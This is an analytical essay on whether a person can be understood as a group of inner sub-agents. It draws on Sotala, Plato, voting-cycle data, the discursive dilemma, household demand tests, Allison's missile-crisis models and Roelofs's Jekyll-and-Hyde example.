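Kaj Sotala had doubted that utility functions were useful models of people, and in 2019 he developed an alternative in *Multiagent Models of Mind*, a series of LessWrong posts. In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* he combines IFS with neuroscience to explain why people sometimes change a bad habit easily and sometimes can't. He calls people coherent if they switch to a better strategy for reaching their goals when they become aware of one.

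In Sotala's model, a planning sub-agent looks for the best thing to do, but protectors can overrule it to prevent a repeat of some past disaster. He imagines Eric, who grew up in a home where disagreeing was unsafe and developed a protector that makes him say yes to everything. As an adult, he takes on too much. A second protector then keeps him away from people who might ask for something, and when this isn't enough, a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse. Each new protector responds to problems the last one caused. This arrangement may work tolerably well until Eric's circumstances change.

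Sotala uses a model from Peter Redgrave and others to explain how the brain settles on one action. Several brain systems send "bids" for or against an action to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. The leading bid suppresses the others until one action is dominant. In a bored man, a habit may bid for checking his phone while a planning system bids for letting his mind wander. Sotala suggests that bids carry more weight when more is at stake, so the brain does something like an expected utility calculation. He concludes that people change when the system as a whole assigns a high enough probability to the new behaviour being better, no powerful protector blocks it, and they have enough slack in their lives to try it. On this account, akrasia, or acting against one's better judgment, is disagreement among sub-agents.

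This account covers more than a list of separate biases would, but most of its sub-agents aren't agents in the full sense. Sotala says he is drastically simplifying when he calls the phone habit a sub-agent. The protectors have clearer goals, but when Eric's first protector stops working well, it keeps making him say yes instead of finding a better method. His mind then adds another protector, just as a set of fixed rules grows by adding another rule.

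His reasons why some habits are hard to break would also make a single learner hesitate. For instance, the benefits of the new behaviour may be distant or uncertain, or the old behaviour may occasionally bring a large reward. And if an observer can explain any failure to change by supposing a hidden protector, no failure can count against the theory. To test it, a therapist would have to identify the protector in advance and predict which changes it will block and which it will allow.

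Sotala also quotes an example closer to real agency, from Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*. Minsky was getting sleepy while working on a problem, so he imagined that a rival was about to solve it, and his anger kept him awake. He describes this as his agency for Work exploiting Anger to stop Sleep. In this case, something found an indirect way to reach its goal when the direct way was blocked. But a single person who knows what makes him angry could use the same trick on himself, just as he could set an alarm.

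### Plato's thirsty man

The idea that inner conflict reveals separate parts goes back at least to Book IV of Plato's *Republic*. Plato starts from the principle that one thing can't do or undergo opposites at the same time, in the same respect and in relation to the same thing. A spinning top seems to move and stand still at once, but he answers that its axis stands still while its edge goes round. He then describes people who are thirsty but refuse to drink. Something in them pulls towards the drink and something else holds them back, so by the principle these must be different parts, which he calls appetite and reason.

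Plato adds a third part, spirit, because of Leontius, a man who longs to look at a pile of corpses and is disgusted with himself for it. As Roelofs retells the story, Leontius finally gives in and shouts at his own eyes, "look, you wretches". Plato thinks his anger can't belong to the same part as the appetite it opposes. He then compares the three parts to the classes of a city.

The weak step is the claim that the thirsty man's desires are opposites in the sense the principle requires. It would be contradictory for him both to want to drink and not to want to, but he can want to drink and also want not to drink, because these are two desires with different grounds. He may want the water because his throat is dry and refuse it because he thinks it is contaminated. One agent can recognise both reasons, like the woman who prefers one job for its pay and another for its location. If she takes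 the better-paid job, she may still regret the commute, and explaining that regret doesn't require a second agent.

The argument would also divide a person into too many parts. A man can be too tired to cook and too hungry to sleep, so appetite would need one part for food and another for rest, and every new conflict would divide him further. Plato could reply that only some conflicts divide a person, such as those in which someone rejects their own desire, as Leontius does when he is angry at wanting to look. But a single agent can disapprove of her own desires, for example if she enjoys gossip and wishes she didn't.

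Leontius would be better evidence for Plato's view that the soul has parts if he had decided to go home and then invented an errand that took him past the corpses. His longing to look would then have found another way to get him to the corpses after he had decided to leave. Even so, he might have only one planner, which made up the errand because he still wanted to look.

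## How electorates, committees, households and states behave

Like Plato, modern writers who divide a person into parts often compare the parts with the members of a group, such as a parliament or a committee. These comparisons rest on assumptions about groups, for example that majorities often prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or that two people who share a budget spend differently from one person. Researchers have tested both assumptions on real groups.

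### How often majorities are circular

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. If there is none, and no two options tie, the top options beat one another in a circle, as the three jobs did.

Voters who ranked candidates at random would produce many such circles. *Minimax is the best electoral system after all* (2016) reports simulations in which 75 voters gave each candidate a random rating. With five candidates, 2,595 of 10,000 simulated elections had no Condorcet winner. With 40 candidates, 8,082 had none.

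Real electorates are much more orderly. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, examined the ranked ballots from 538 American elections, 1,070 Scottish council elections and 328 Australian elections. Only two of the American elections, 14 of the Scottish and none of the Australian lacked a Condorcet winner, or 0.8% of the total. Most Scottish elections fill several seats at once. *Paradoxical Oddities in Two Multiwinner Elections from Scotland* (2023) found that voters clearly favoured one whole set of candidates in all but 18 of 1,079 elections.

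A few votes can be enough to break one of these rare circles. In a Minneapolis council election in 2021, with roughly 10,000 voters, Arab beat Gordon by 225 votes head to head, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73 and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight of the people who ranked Worlobah above Arab had swapped the two, Arab would have beaten everyone.

Small groups choosing among many options more often lack a Condorcet winner. Todd and Volić also looked at 22,309 online polls, and about 26% had none. The polls that did have one averaged only 33 ballots for nine options. Ties are common in polls that small, so some of the 26% will be ties rather than circles. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) separates ties from circles in a collection that also treats sports results and rankings of cities as elections. One option beat all the others in 86% of its cases. In another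 8%, the best option was unbeaten but tied with at least one rival, and the remaining 6% had no unbeaten option. Only 37% of the cases based on city rankings had an outright winner.

Ranked ballots come from only a handful of countries, so Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, used surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries. Over 400,000 people had rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and each person's ratings were converted into a ranking. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a circle at the top, and only one of the 41 presidential elections did, in Peru in 2011. When the researchers redrew the Peruvian sample 10,000 times, 74% of the new samples had no circle, and the original circle disappeared once they corrected for groups of voters that the survey had under-represented. Other researchers have found probable circles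 in the Danish election of 1994 and the American presidential election of 2016, so the true number isn't zero, but it is far below what random rankings would give.

This seems to be because voters broadly agree on how the options are arranged, even when they disagree about which is best. If parties run from left to right and people prefer parties near their own position, few will put the middle party last, so Sen's condition for avoiding circles nearly holds. In the Netherlands in 2017, fewer than 20% of respondents ranked the centrist D66 below both the conservative VVD and the green GroenLinks.

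This protects the order even when the margins are small. Among 938 Dutch respondents, the VVD led GroenLinks by 376 to 368, and D66 led the VVD by 342 to 327 and also led GroenLinks. A cycle would form if GroenLinks overtook the VVD and the VVD overtook D66. Sixteen extra respondents who all ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 third could reverse both results. But only 50 of the 938 had that ranking, so the chance of drawing sixteen such people in a row is (50/938)¹⁶, which is practically zero.

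An electorate may not choose the option its majorities favour, even when those majorities rank the options consistently. In the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, Kurt Wright had the most first choices, Bob Kiss won under the city's instant-runoff rule, and Andy Montroll would have beaten either of them head to head. Barbaro and Kurella found that under proportional representation, the Condorcet winner (the party that would beat every other head to head) became the largest party only 61% of the time. The Dutch party D66 was the Condorcet winner in 2017 with 12% of the vote. Predicting an electorate's choice therefore requires knowing its voting rule as well as its members' rankings.

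Circles are harder to count in legislatures, because members vote on only a few of the possible pairs of options. The political scientist William Riker argued that the US House of Representatives had circular majorities in 1956, when it added a ban on aid to segregated schools to a school-building bill and then rejected the amended bill. In his account, one majority preferred the original bill to no bill, another preferred no bill to the amended bill, and a third preferred the amended bill to the original. Gerry Mackie later disputed this and most of Riker's other examples, because Riker had partly guessed the members' rankings.

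### Three judges and two questions

Groups also have to combine judgments about facts, and majorities can contradict themselves even when nobody is ranking options. The philosopher Philip Pettit gives an example in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, building on work by the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges must find a defendant liable if, and only if, he caused the harm and had a duty of care.

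| | Caused the harm? | Duty of care? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The defendant is found not liable if the court votes only on liability, but liable if it votes on the premises and derives the verdict from them. Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma, because a group has to choose between following the majority view of its members on every question and having consistent views.

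The two procedures can give different results even when the members are unanimous. In another of Pettit's examples, three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy protection against electric shocks. They agree that this is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the protection works and the loss of pay is bearable. One worker doubts the danger, one doubts the protection, and one can't bear the loss. All three therefore oppose the plan, although each condition has the support of two workers.

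In 2002 Pettit and Christian List proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. Suppose a group must judge two propositions and their conjunction, and that every member has consistent views on all of them. No rule for combining the members' views can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of members' views.
- It gives every member's view the same weight.
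- It treats all propositions alike, so that if a certain pattern of support is enough for one proposition, it is enough for any other.
- The group's views are complete and consistent. It accepts each proposition or its negation but never both, and it accepts whatever follows from its other views.

The case of the three judges shows why. Under the second and third conditions, whether the court accepts a proposition can depend only on how many judges accept it. Suppose two judges are enough. The court then accepts that the defendant caused the harm, that he had a duty of care and that he isn't liable, which is inconsistent. Now suppose two aren't enough. The court can't accept that he caused the harm, so it must accept that he didn't, although only Judge B thinks so. One judge must therefore be enough. But Judge C thinks he is liable, so the court must accept that too, which contradicts its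 finding that he didn't cause the harm.

The result resembles Arrow's theorem, with judgments in place of rankings. A group can avoid it by giving up one of the conditions. A court that votes on the premises and deduces the verdict from them gives up the third condition, because it counts votes on some propositions and ignores votes on others. A group that requires unanimity gives up completeness, so it will often have no view.

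### When a group counts as an agent

Pettit thinks any group with a lasting purpose will eventually face the dilemma, because its earlier decisions limit what it can consistently decide later. He imagines a political party that resolves in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it considers increasing all other spending too. Different majorities could favour each of the three positions, even though every member's own budget is consistent. A party that adopted all three would be ridiculed, so it has to let its earlier decisions settle some later ones, whatever the majority now thinks.

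Pettit argues that a group that does this is an agent in its own right. It forms judgments and intentions, acts on them, and revises them when they conflict. He admits that it is an unusual agent, since it has no perception or memory apart from its members' and can accept or reject a proposition but can't believe it to a degree. But an electorate that approves a tax cut in one referendum and a new hospital in the next has nobody to make the two decisions consistent, so by Pettit's standard it is a collection of people rather than a collective agent.

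Anthony Quinton argued against group minds in the 1970s. He thought that saying the working class is determined to resist a law only means that all or most workers are. Pettit replies that this can't be right for the worker-owned company, because if the company decides by voting on each reason, it accepts a pay sacrifice that every member rejects.

The reply shows that a group's judgments aren't always the sum of its members' judgments, but not that anything other than the members does the thinking. Someone at the party's September meeting has to notice that the new spending conflicts with the tax pledge, and the others have to accept that the pledge binds them. Pettit could agree with all this, because he doesn't claim that groups have a consciousness of their own or could exist without members. The remaining dispute is over whether an agent needs more than consistent judgments and the actions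 that follow from them.

### Are groups more consistent than individuals?

In experiments, whether groups are more consistent than individuals depends on the kind of consistency tested. In 1999 John Bone, John Hey and John Suckling tested people alone and in groups for the common ratio effect, a violation of expected utility theory, and found that the groups followed the theory no more closely. Ian Bateman and Alistair Munro reported in 2005 that established couples choosing between lotteries together violated the theory in much the same ways as individuals.

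Groups do better than individuals when a choice has a clearly right answer. Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin (2007) gave people choices in which one option offered a better chance of winning the same prize, though they had to reason about probabilities to see it. Groups took the worse option less often than individuals did, and larger groups took it less often than smaller ones.

How members settle disagreements may account for the difference. Suppose that 60% of people would make a certain mistake alone. If one person who sees the right answer can always convince the rest, a group of three goes wrong only when all three members do, which happens 22% of the time (0.6³). If the group votes instead, it goes wrong whenever at least two members do, which happens 65% of the time, slightly more often than for one person alone. If only 40% of people would make the mistake alone, voting lowers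 the rate to 35%. The psychologists Norbert Kerr, Robert MacCoun and Geoffrey Kramer similarly concluded in a 1996 review that groups amplify some biases and reduce others, depending on how many members start out biased and how the group decides.

On this account, groups are no more consistent than individuals in common ratio problems because no member can prove to the others that taking the sure 16 francs is a mistake. Jackson and Yariv showed that when the members of a group differ in patience, combining their preferences can create a present bias that none of them has.

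### One budget, two people

Economists long treated a household as a single consumer with one utility function, though many households contain two adults who may want different things. In *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations* (1998), Browning and Chiappori worked out how the spending of two people who bargain should differ from the spending of one, and looked for that difference in Canadian survey data.

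A single utility function requires a certain symmetry in how purchases respond to prices. Let xᵢ be the amount of good i that a consumer buys, pⱼ the price of good j and m the total spent. When pⱼ rises slightly, we compensate the consumer with just enough money to go on buying the old bundle. The effect on purchases of good i, per unit of the price rise, is

sᵢⱼ = ∂xᵢ/∂pⱼ + xⱼ ∂xᵢ/∂m.

The first term is the direct effect of the price, and the second is the effect of the compensation. If the consumer maximises one utility function, sᵢⱼ = sⱼᵢ for every pair of goods. Economists call this equality Slutsky symmetry.

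For example, suppose a woman with £100 always spends 30% of it on tea, 20% on coffee and the rest on other things, and every price is £1. She buys 30 units of tea and 20 of coffee. If coffee goes up by a penny, she needs 20p in compensation, and she spends 30% of that on tea, which buys another 0.06 of a unit. If tea goes up by a penny instead, she needs 30p and spends 20% of it on coffee, which also buys another 0.06 of a unit.

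Suppose instead that the £100 belongs to a couple who have £50 each. One spends 60% on tea and nothing on coffee, the other spends 40% on coffee and nothing on tea, and both spend the rest on other things. As long as they split the money equally, they buy the same things as the single woman, and nobody could distinguish them from her by their spending. As in Harsanyi's point about weighted sums, a couple with fixed weights acts like one person.

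But prices may affect how the couple divide their money. Suppose that whenever coffee goes up by a penny, they also agree to move 10p from the coffee drinker to the tea drinker. The tea drinker spends 6p of it on tea, so the household now buys 0.12 of a unit more tea. If a penny rise in the price of tea moves no money between them, the household still buys only 0.06 of a unit more coffee. The symmetry no longer holds, even though both partners are consistent and neither could do better without making the other worse off.

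The departure from symmetry has a pattern of its own. Moving 10p adds 6p to spending on tea and takes 4p from coffee and 2p from other things. Any other price change that shifts money between the partners must alter their spending in the same proportions, 6 to −4 to −2. In general, for two people who bargain efficiently,

sᵢⱼ = σᵢⱼ + uᵢvⱼ,

where σᵢⱼ is symmetric, uᵢ is how purchases of good i respond when one partner gains influence, and vⱼ is how far a compensated rise in the price of good j shifts that influence. Mathematicians say that the extra part has rank one. With k people in the household, its rank can be as high as k − 1. The condition has no force unless the data cover at least five goods, because with fewer goods any departure from symmetry has this form.

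Using the same test and the same kind of data, Browning and Chiappori rejected symmetry for couples but not for people living alone. The couples' spending was consistent with the weaker condition for two people who bargain efficiently. The test therefore gave a sign of two decision-makers only in the households that had two.

### Later evidence on households

Other evidence counts against treating couples as one consumer. If a household has one utility function, its spending should not depend on which parent receives the income. In the late 1970s Britain replaced a tax allowance for children, which mostly raised fathers' take-home pay, with a cash benefit paid to mothers. Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales (1997) found that families then spent more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's.

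Not all couples bargain efficiently, however. Christopher Udry (1996) studied farming households in Burkina Faso in which husbands and wives had separate plots. Women's plots yielded less than men's plots with the same crop in the same year, partly because nearly all the fertiliser went to the men's. Udry estimated that these households lost about 6% of their output by using labour and fertiliser on the wrong plots. Moving some of both to the women's plots would have produced a gain that the couple could have shared.

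For individuals, the evidence is favourable but less firm. Dette and Hoderlein developed a test that assumes much less about the form of people's demand, applied it to Canadian individuals, and found rationality an acceptable description of them. They tested a companion condition to symmetry, which implies among other things that people never buy more of a good after a compensated rise in its price. Haag, Hoderlein and Pendakur (2009), in *Testing and imposing Slutsky symmetry in nonparametric demand systems*, warn that earlier tests of symmetry with flexible methods had little power, so they could easily miss a real violation. Gunsilius and Sithole (2025), in *Nonparametric Testability of Slutsky Symmetry*, were still asking whether symmetry can be tested at all without assuming a form for demand.

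Browning and Chiappori's finding is the nearest thing to a direct test of whether there is one decision-maker or two. It is evidence against one kind of inner plurality, in which two sub-agents bargain over the budget and prices affect which has more influence. Cheap wine, for instance, might strengthen the part of a person that wants to go out. If people who live alone were like this, their spending should have shown the same asymmetry as the couples', but the surveys gave no sign of it.

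A person could be several agents in other ways and still pass the test. Sub-agents with fixed influence would look like one consumer, as the couple with an equal split did. Sub-agents whose influence depended on mood or time of day would mostly add random variation, because moods don't depend on prices. The surveys also record spending in broad categories over long periods, so they might not show a smoker's nightly struggle with himself. Each survey combines the purchases of many single people, so it shows more about their average behaviour than about any one of them.

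The couples' failure is not conclusive evidence of two decision-makers either. In the supermarket data of Echenique and colleagues, by contrast, smaller households had the more severe violations. Sensitivity to the source of money also does not always require two people, since a label on the money seems to be enough. When the British government gives pensioners a cash payment labelled as help with winter fuel, they spend nearly half of it on fuel, according to a 2014 study by Timothy Beatty, Laura Blow, Thomas Crossley and Cormac O'Dea. The researchers would have expected about 3% if the money had been ordinary income.

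### Markets as one consumer

Economists often go further and describe a whole market by one representative consumer, whose purchases equal everybody's combined. The economist William Gorman showed in 1953 that this is possible for every distribution of income only if everyone, rich or poor, would spend an extra pound in the same way. People may still differ in what they buy with their first pounds.

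Suppose the condition fails because Ann spends 10p of each extra pound on wine and Bob spends 30p. Moving £100 from Ann to Bob then raises their combined spending on wine by £20. Prices and total income haven't changed, so no single consumer with one utility function would buy more wine. The condition almost always fails in practice, since poorer families spend a much larger part of an extra pound on food than richer ones do. A representative consumer can also exist if each person always gets the same share of total income and always divides their spending between goods in the same proportions, but this isn't realistic either.

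Without such conditions, a market may behave in ways that no person would. Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed in the 1970s that consumers who each maximise a utility function can together produce almost any pattern of market demand. Even when a representative consumer exists, its preferences can differ from those of the people it represents. Alan Kirman (1992) discusses cases in which the representative consumer prefers the first of two situations while every actual consumer prefers the second.

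Markets can also be more orderly than the people in them. Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that shoppers who choose at random still buy less of a good, on average, when its price rises, because they can afford less of it. Suppose each shopper has m to spend on two goods and picks a random point on the budget line. On average they spend half their money on each good, so they buy m/(2p₁) of the first, where p₁ is its price. Someone who maximises log x₁ + log x₂ would buy exactly that amount, so that utility function describes the shoppers' average demand even though none of them has any preferences.

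### Three accounts of the missile crisis

Governments make decisions less often than shoppers do, so the evidence about states consists mostly of case studies. The best-known is Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), about the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev withdrew the missiles. Allison explained these events in three ways.

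Graham Allison's first model of the Cuban missile crisis treats each state as one rational actor. On this account, the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba as a cheap way to reduce the American lead in long-range missiles. The United States chose a blockade because it was firmer than a protest, was less dangerous than an air strike, and left the next move to Khrushchev.

This leaves some details unexplained. The Soviet Union shipped the missiles in great secrecy, but its crews built the launch sites without camouflage and in the usual Soviet layout, so American analysts recognised them in photographs. Allison's second model, which treats a government as a set of organisations that follow standard procedures, helps to explain this. The crews built the sites as they did at home, where they had no need to hide them. The model also helps to explain why ten days passed between the American decision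 to photograph western Cuba and the flight that found the missiles. The CIA and the Air Force spent part of that time arguing over whose pilot should fly.

In the third model, a decision results from bargaining between officials who want different things. The military chiefs pressed for an air strike. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, came to favour a blockade, and the president joined them after the Air Force said it couldn't guarantee to destroy every missile. In this account, a coalition produced the blockade, and the United States might have attacked if different officials had been involved.

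Only the third model describes something like sub-agents with rival goals. A construction manual has no goals, but following one can explain why a government's actions may not fit its plan. The uncamouflaged sites are good evidence for the second model because leaving them uncamouflaged defeated a purpose that the Soviet government clearly had. The evidence for the third is weaker. Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that a president chooses his advisers and decides which of them to listen to, so the outcome may reflect his own values more than any bargain. Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond argued in 1992 that Allison had made his first model too simple. A single rational actor can be uncertain or think several moves ahead, and might have chosen a blockade for those reasons.

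### Wendt's case for states as persons

Most scholars of international relations write that China wants this or France fears that, but regard this as a convenient way of speaking. Alexander Wendt argued in *The State as Person in International Theory* (2004) that states really are persons. His main reason is that people can often predict what a state will do by attributing beliefs and intentions to it, and nobody knows how to make the same predictions from facts about millions of separate citizens. Wendt thinks that when a theory about unobservable things keeps succeeding, we have reason to believe those things exist, as we do with electrons.

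He also argues that a state's intentions aren't simply its members' intentions. France can keep a commitment after everyone who made it has died, and different sets of officials could carry out the same policy. Shared rules about who may decide, and in whose name, make these people's separate acts the acts of one state.

Wendt considers whether states meet three possible criteria for being a person. He is most confident that they have intentions. He thinks they may also count as organisms, somewhat as an ant colony does, and he is most doubtful that they have a collective consciousness.

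Colin Wight, replying in the same year, objected that only people in particular positions can use a state's powers, and that calling the state an agent hides who did what. Allison's evidence partly supports this, since "the United States chose a blockade" leaves out the quarrel that produced the choice. But Wendt can accept that there was a quarrel, because his argument depends on whether the state's aims predict its behaviour better than a list of the officials and their disagreements does. They may do so for an alliance that lasts for decades but not for the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis.

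## How far a collective can stand in for a person

Wendt compared states to persons. People who believe in sub-agents do the reverse and treat a person as something like a state or an electorate. Research on real groups can help them only if the parts of a person resemble the members of a group in the ways that produce the group's behaviour.

### Plato's city and soul

In the *Republic*, Socrates looks for justice in a city before looking for it in a person, because he expects it to be easier to see there. He decides that a city is just when its rulers, soldiers and producers each do their own work. Since the soul also has three parts, a person should be just when reason, spirit and appetite each do theirs, with reason in charge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato’s Ethics and Politics in The Republic* points out that the comparison needs only to suggest an account of personal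 justice, which Socrates could then defend separately. But at times he seems to claim that what is true of the city must be true of the person.

In a 1973 essay, the philosopher Bernard Williams found two claims behind the analogy between city and soul in Plato's *Republic*. One is that whatever makes a city just also makes a person just. The other is that a city gets its character from its people, as when Socrates says that cities are spirited because spirited people live in them. But groups don't get every quality from their members. *Bernard Williams on "The analogy of city and soul in the Republic"*, a set of university course notes, gives the example of a crowd of sailors. If the crowd is angry, its sailors are angry, but it can be large without its sailors being large.

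If a city is just because its people are just, and the same explanation holds for a person, then a person is just because his parts are just, each part is just because its own parts are just, and so on without end. Socrates can stop the regress by saying that a thing is just when its parts do their own work, whatever those parts are like. But as Singpurwalla (2007) explains in a review of a book by G. R. F. Ferrari, this conflicts with the claim that a just city has just people. Appetite presumably rules the city's producers, and Socrates doesn't think people ruled by appetite are just.

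Williams also considered a weaker rule, that a city takes its character from its leading citizens. This rule fails for democracies, because Plato's democratic person pursues whatever he happens to want at the moment, whereas the people who run a democratic city have every kind of character. A varied population needn't make a city changeable. In Barbaro and Kurella's surveys of national elections, voters with very different tastes almost always produced an orderly majority ranking.

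Yu (2017) replies in *Unpacking the City-Soul Analogy* that the rule about parts applies only to cities and their citizens, so there is no regress. Ferrari drops the rule and says that a city and a soul only share a structure. Singpurwalla objects that Plato himself traces constitutions to the characters of the people living under them.

Whichever reading of Plato is right, these replies defend the analogy between a city and a person by giving up the step that a theory of sub-agents needs. We can explain an electorate's choice by its voters because we already understand what it means for a voter to want something. If a person and a city share only a structure, we have no reason to think that a person's parts want anything.

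### An election among neurons

Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch made a modern comparison of this kind (Crick and Koch, 2003). They proposed that coalitions of neurons compete, and that the winner determines what a person is conscious of. They compared the brain's early, unconscious processing to the primaries before an election, and the winning coalition to a party that stays in power for some time and tries to influence what happens next. They also compared attention to the journalists and pollsters who get voters to focus on some issues rather than others. They thought the timing might be closer to that of British elections, which come at irregular intervals.

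Comparing the brain to an election fits some of what people experience, but it adds nothing to a theory of competing coalitions of neurons. When each eye is shown a different picture, a person usually sees one for a few seconds and then the other, switching at irregular intervals. The coalition theory already predicts this. The comparison would add something only if neurons voted, and a neuron that responds to faces has no preference for seeing a face.

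People's choices show the attraction effect, which a literal inner election couldn't produce if each voter had a fixed ranking and voted for their favourite. Adding a flat that none of the voters wants couldn't win votes for another flat. Crick and Koch were explaining awareness and never claimed that choices work this way. They called the analogy crude and treated it as a source of ideas for experiments to confirm.

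### What a part needs to be an agent

A part of a person is an agent if it has its own beliefs and goals and acts in ways that fit them. A search for new means of reaching a goal is therefore a good sign of a sub-agent. For example, a part that wants biscuits will lead a dieter to their new hiding place only if it can use what she has learned about where they are. The part can share its beliefs with the rest of her, as long as it can use them for its own goal.

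Scholars disagree about whether Plato's appetite meets this standard. Bobonich, in *Agency in Plato’s Republic*, argues that appetite can work out how to get what it wants. Hendrik Lorenz disagrees, and describes a woman who disapproves of smoking but craves a cigarette and realises she could buy some at the corner shop. He thinks her reason supplies a picture of the whole trip and the craving moves her to make it, so only her reason does any planning. *How Smart is the Appetitive Part of the Soul?* objects that reason wouldn't work out how to satisfy a desire it rejects. The objection is plausible for a long scheme such as embezzling money, but less so here, because she can hardly help knowing the way to the shop.

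If appetite does its own planning, it can disagree with itself, for instance when the smoker wants to go out for a cigarette but also wants to stay inside because it is freezing. Plato could avoid dividing appetite again by saying that it weighs the cigarette against the cold, but then the smoker could weigh the cigarette against her health in the same way.

Annas (1981), in *An Introduction to Plato's Republic*, points out that Plato introduces the parts to explain conflict within a person, but describes them as wanting things, fighting and agreeing, as whole people do. This raises the general worry that the parts would need parts of their own, and so on. She answers that they don't, because they are simpler than the person. Bobonich thinks that a version of this regress remains and that parts this much like agents would destroy the unity of the person.

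Annas's answer can work, because something much simpler than a person can still be an agent. A chess program has one goal and plans well, and its behaviour gives us no reason to look for a conflict inside it. But appetite, as Plato describes it, wants food, drink, sex and money, so it isn't simple in this way. A theory with one planner for each goal would avoid the regress, but it would need a great many planners. *Are Plato's Soul-Parts Psychological Subjects?* (2009) describes a weaker reading, on which the parts are only aspects of a person that tend to conflict. That reading also avoids the regress, but aspects of a person aren't much like citizens.

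The philosopher Donald Davidson divided the mind without putting agents in it. In *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (1982), he discusses a man who moves a branch off a path so that nobody will trip over it. On the way home, the man worries that the branch may be sticking out of the hedge where he threw it. He judges that going back isn't worth the trouble, all things considered, but he goes back anyway. His worry gives him a reason to return. It also makes him ignore his judgment, without giving him a reason to ignore it.

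Davidson thought this sort of influence is easy to understand between two people. If a woman grows a beautiful flower to lure her neighbour into her garden, her wish causes him to come in, but it isn't his reason for coming. He suggested that a mind can contain groups of beliefs and desires that affect one another in the same way. Each group is more consistent than the mind as a whole, and the groups can overlap.

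By the standard above, Davidson's groups aren't agents, and he said that his theory doesn't need a little agent in each division. The man himself goes back to the park, and no part of him has to plan the journey. Davidson's theory describes a person's thinking as having several parts, but it doesn't support the idea that inner agents bargain or vote.

Luke Roelofs goes further in *Composite Subjectivity and Psychological Conflict*, which imagines the respectable Dr Jekyll and the vicious Mr Hyde controlling one body at the same time. They have no secrets from each other. When Jekyll notices that a vulnerable person is alone in the next room, Hyde immediately acts on it. If someone pricks the body's finger, a single pain makes Hyde want revenge and Jekyll wonder why anyone would do that.

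If we count Jekyll and Hyde as either one person or two, we ignore either what divides them or what they share. Roelofs proposes that they are two highly unified subjects who together form a third, less unified one. On this view, ordinary inner conflict differs from theirs only in degree.

Jekyll and Hyde pass the test for agents because Roelofs wrote the story so that each uses their shared beliefs to pursue his own goals. We can use the theory to count subjects once we know how a person's beliefs and desires are connected, but for most people we don't know that these form separate groups, each with its own planning.

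### Parts of a person and members of a group

Roelofs also warns against comparing a mind with a society. The boundaries between parts of a mind can shift, so the parts are more like political parties or subcultures than individual citizens. Much of what is true of groups depends on features of citizens that parts of a person may lack.

Voters exist before an election, and officials can count them. But when people speak of an inner person with thoughts and hopes, they have often made it up for the conversation, as Barnden (1997) notes in *Mind Parts as Persons or other Animate Beings*. This matters because voting cycles depend on how many voters there are. The woman choosing between three jobs had circular preferences because pay ranked them X, Y, Z, interest ranked them Y, Z, X, and location ranked them Z, X, Y. Suppose we count location as three criteria (commute, neighbourhood and climate)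 that all rank the jobs Z, X, Y. Z now beats X by 4 to 1 and Y by 3 to 2, and X beats Y by 4 to 1, so her preferences are no longer circular, although nothing about her or the jobs has changed. Results about majority voting therefore carry over to a person only if there is a fact about how many parts she has.

Members of a group can often leave, which affects what they get when they bargain. In the standard theory, which John Nash published in 1950, two people choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains, with each gain measured against what that person would get without a deal. If they have £100 to divide and would otherwise get nothing, they take £50 each. If one of them could earn £40 elsewhere, that person gets £70, since (70 − 40) × 30 = 900 is the largest possible product. An ambitious part of a person can't move to another body, so it has no outside offer to bargain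 with.

A part of a person can't leave as a spouse can, but it might still refuse to cooperate. In one economic model of marriage, spouses threaten to stop helping each other rather than to divorce. Browning and Chiappori's condition on household spending doesn't depend on what the threat is, so it could apply to parts of a person too. But if a part can't withdraw its cooperation either, it isn't clear what it could bargain with.

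Each member of a group also knows things the others don't. A buyer may hide how much she would pay, and a seller how little he would accept, so they may fail to agree on a price even when both would gain from a trade. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under fairly general conditions, no voluntary way of bargaining can always avoid this without a subsidy. Parts of a person that share a memory should find it harder to hide from each other what they want, so if they are agents who bargain, they should waste less than the farming couples in Burkina Faso did.

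Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that if three or more options can win, any voting rule that always picks a single winner either has a dictator or sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting her ranking. The theorem applies to a person only if her parts report their rankings and can report false ones. A lie works only if the other parts don't know the truth, so Hyde couldn't gain by exaggerating, because Jekyll would know. People do deceive themselves, which may mean that some motives stay hidden from the rest of the mind. But a person can fail to notice a motive even if no part of her is hiding it.

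Shared memories have less effect on the discursive dilemma, in which members with consistent views form a group with inconsistent ones. The three judges could have heard the same evidence and still disagreed. But the dilemma requires each member to have a view on every question, and parts of a person may not. A craving for cigarettes, for example, doesn't involve a view on whether a defendant had a duty of care. A person can also contradict herself even if she isn't made up of parts. She might decide in March to work less, in June to buy a bigger house and in September not to borrow money, each time for what seems a good reason.

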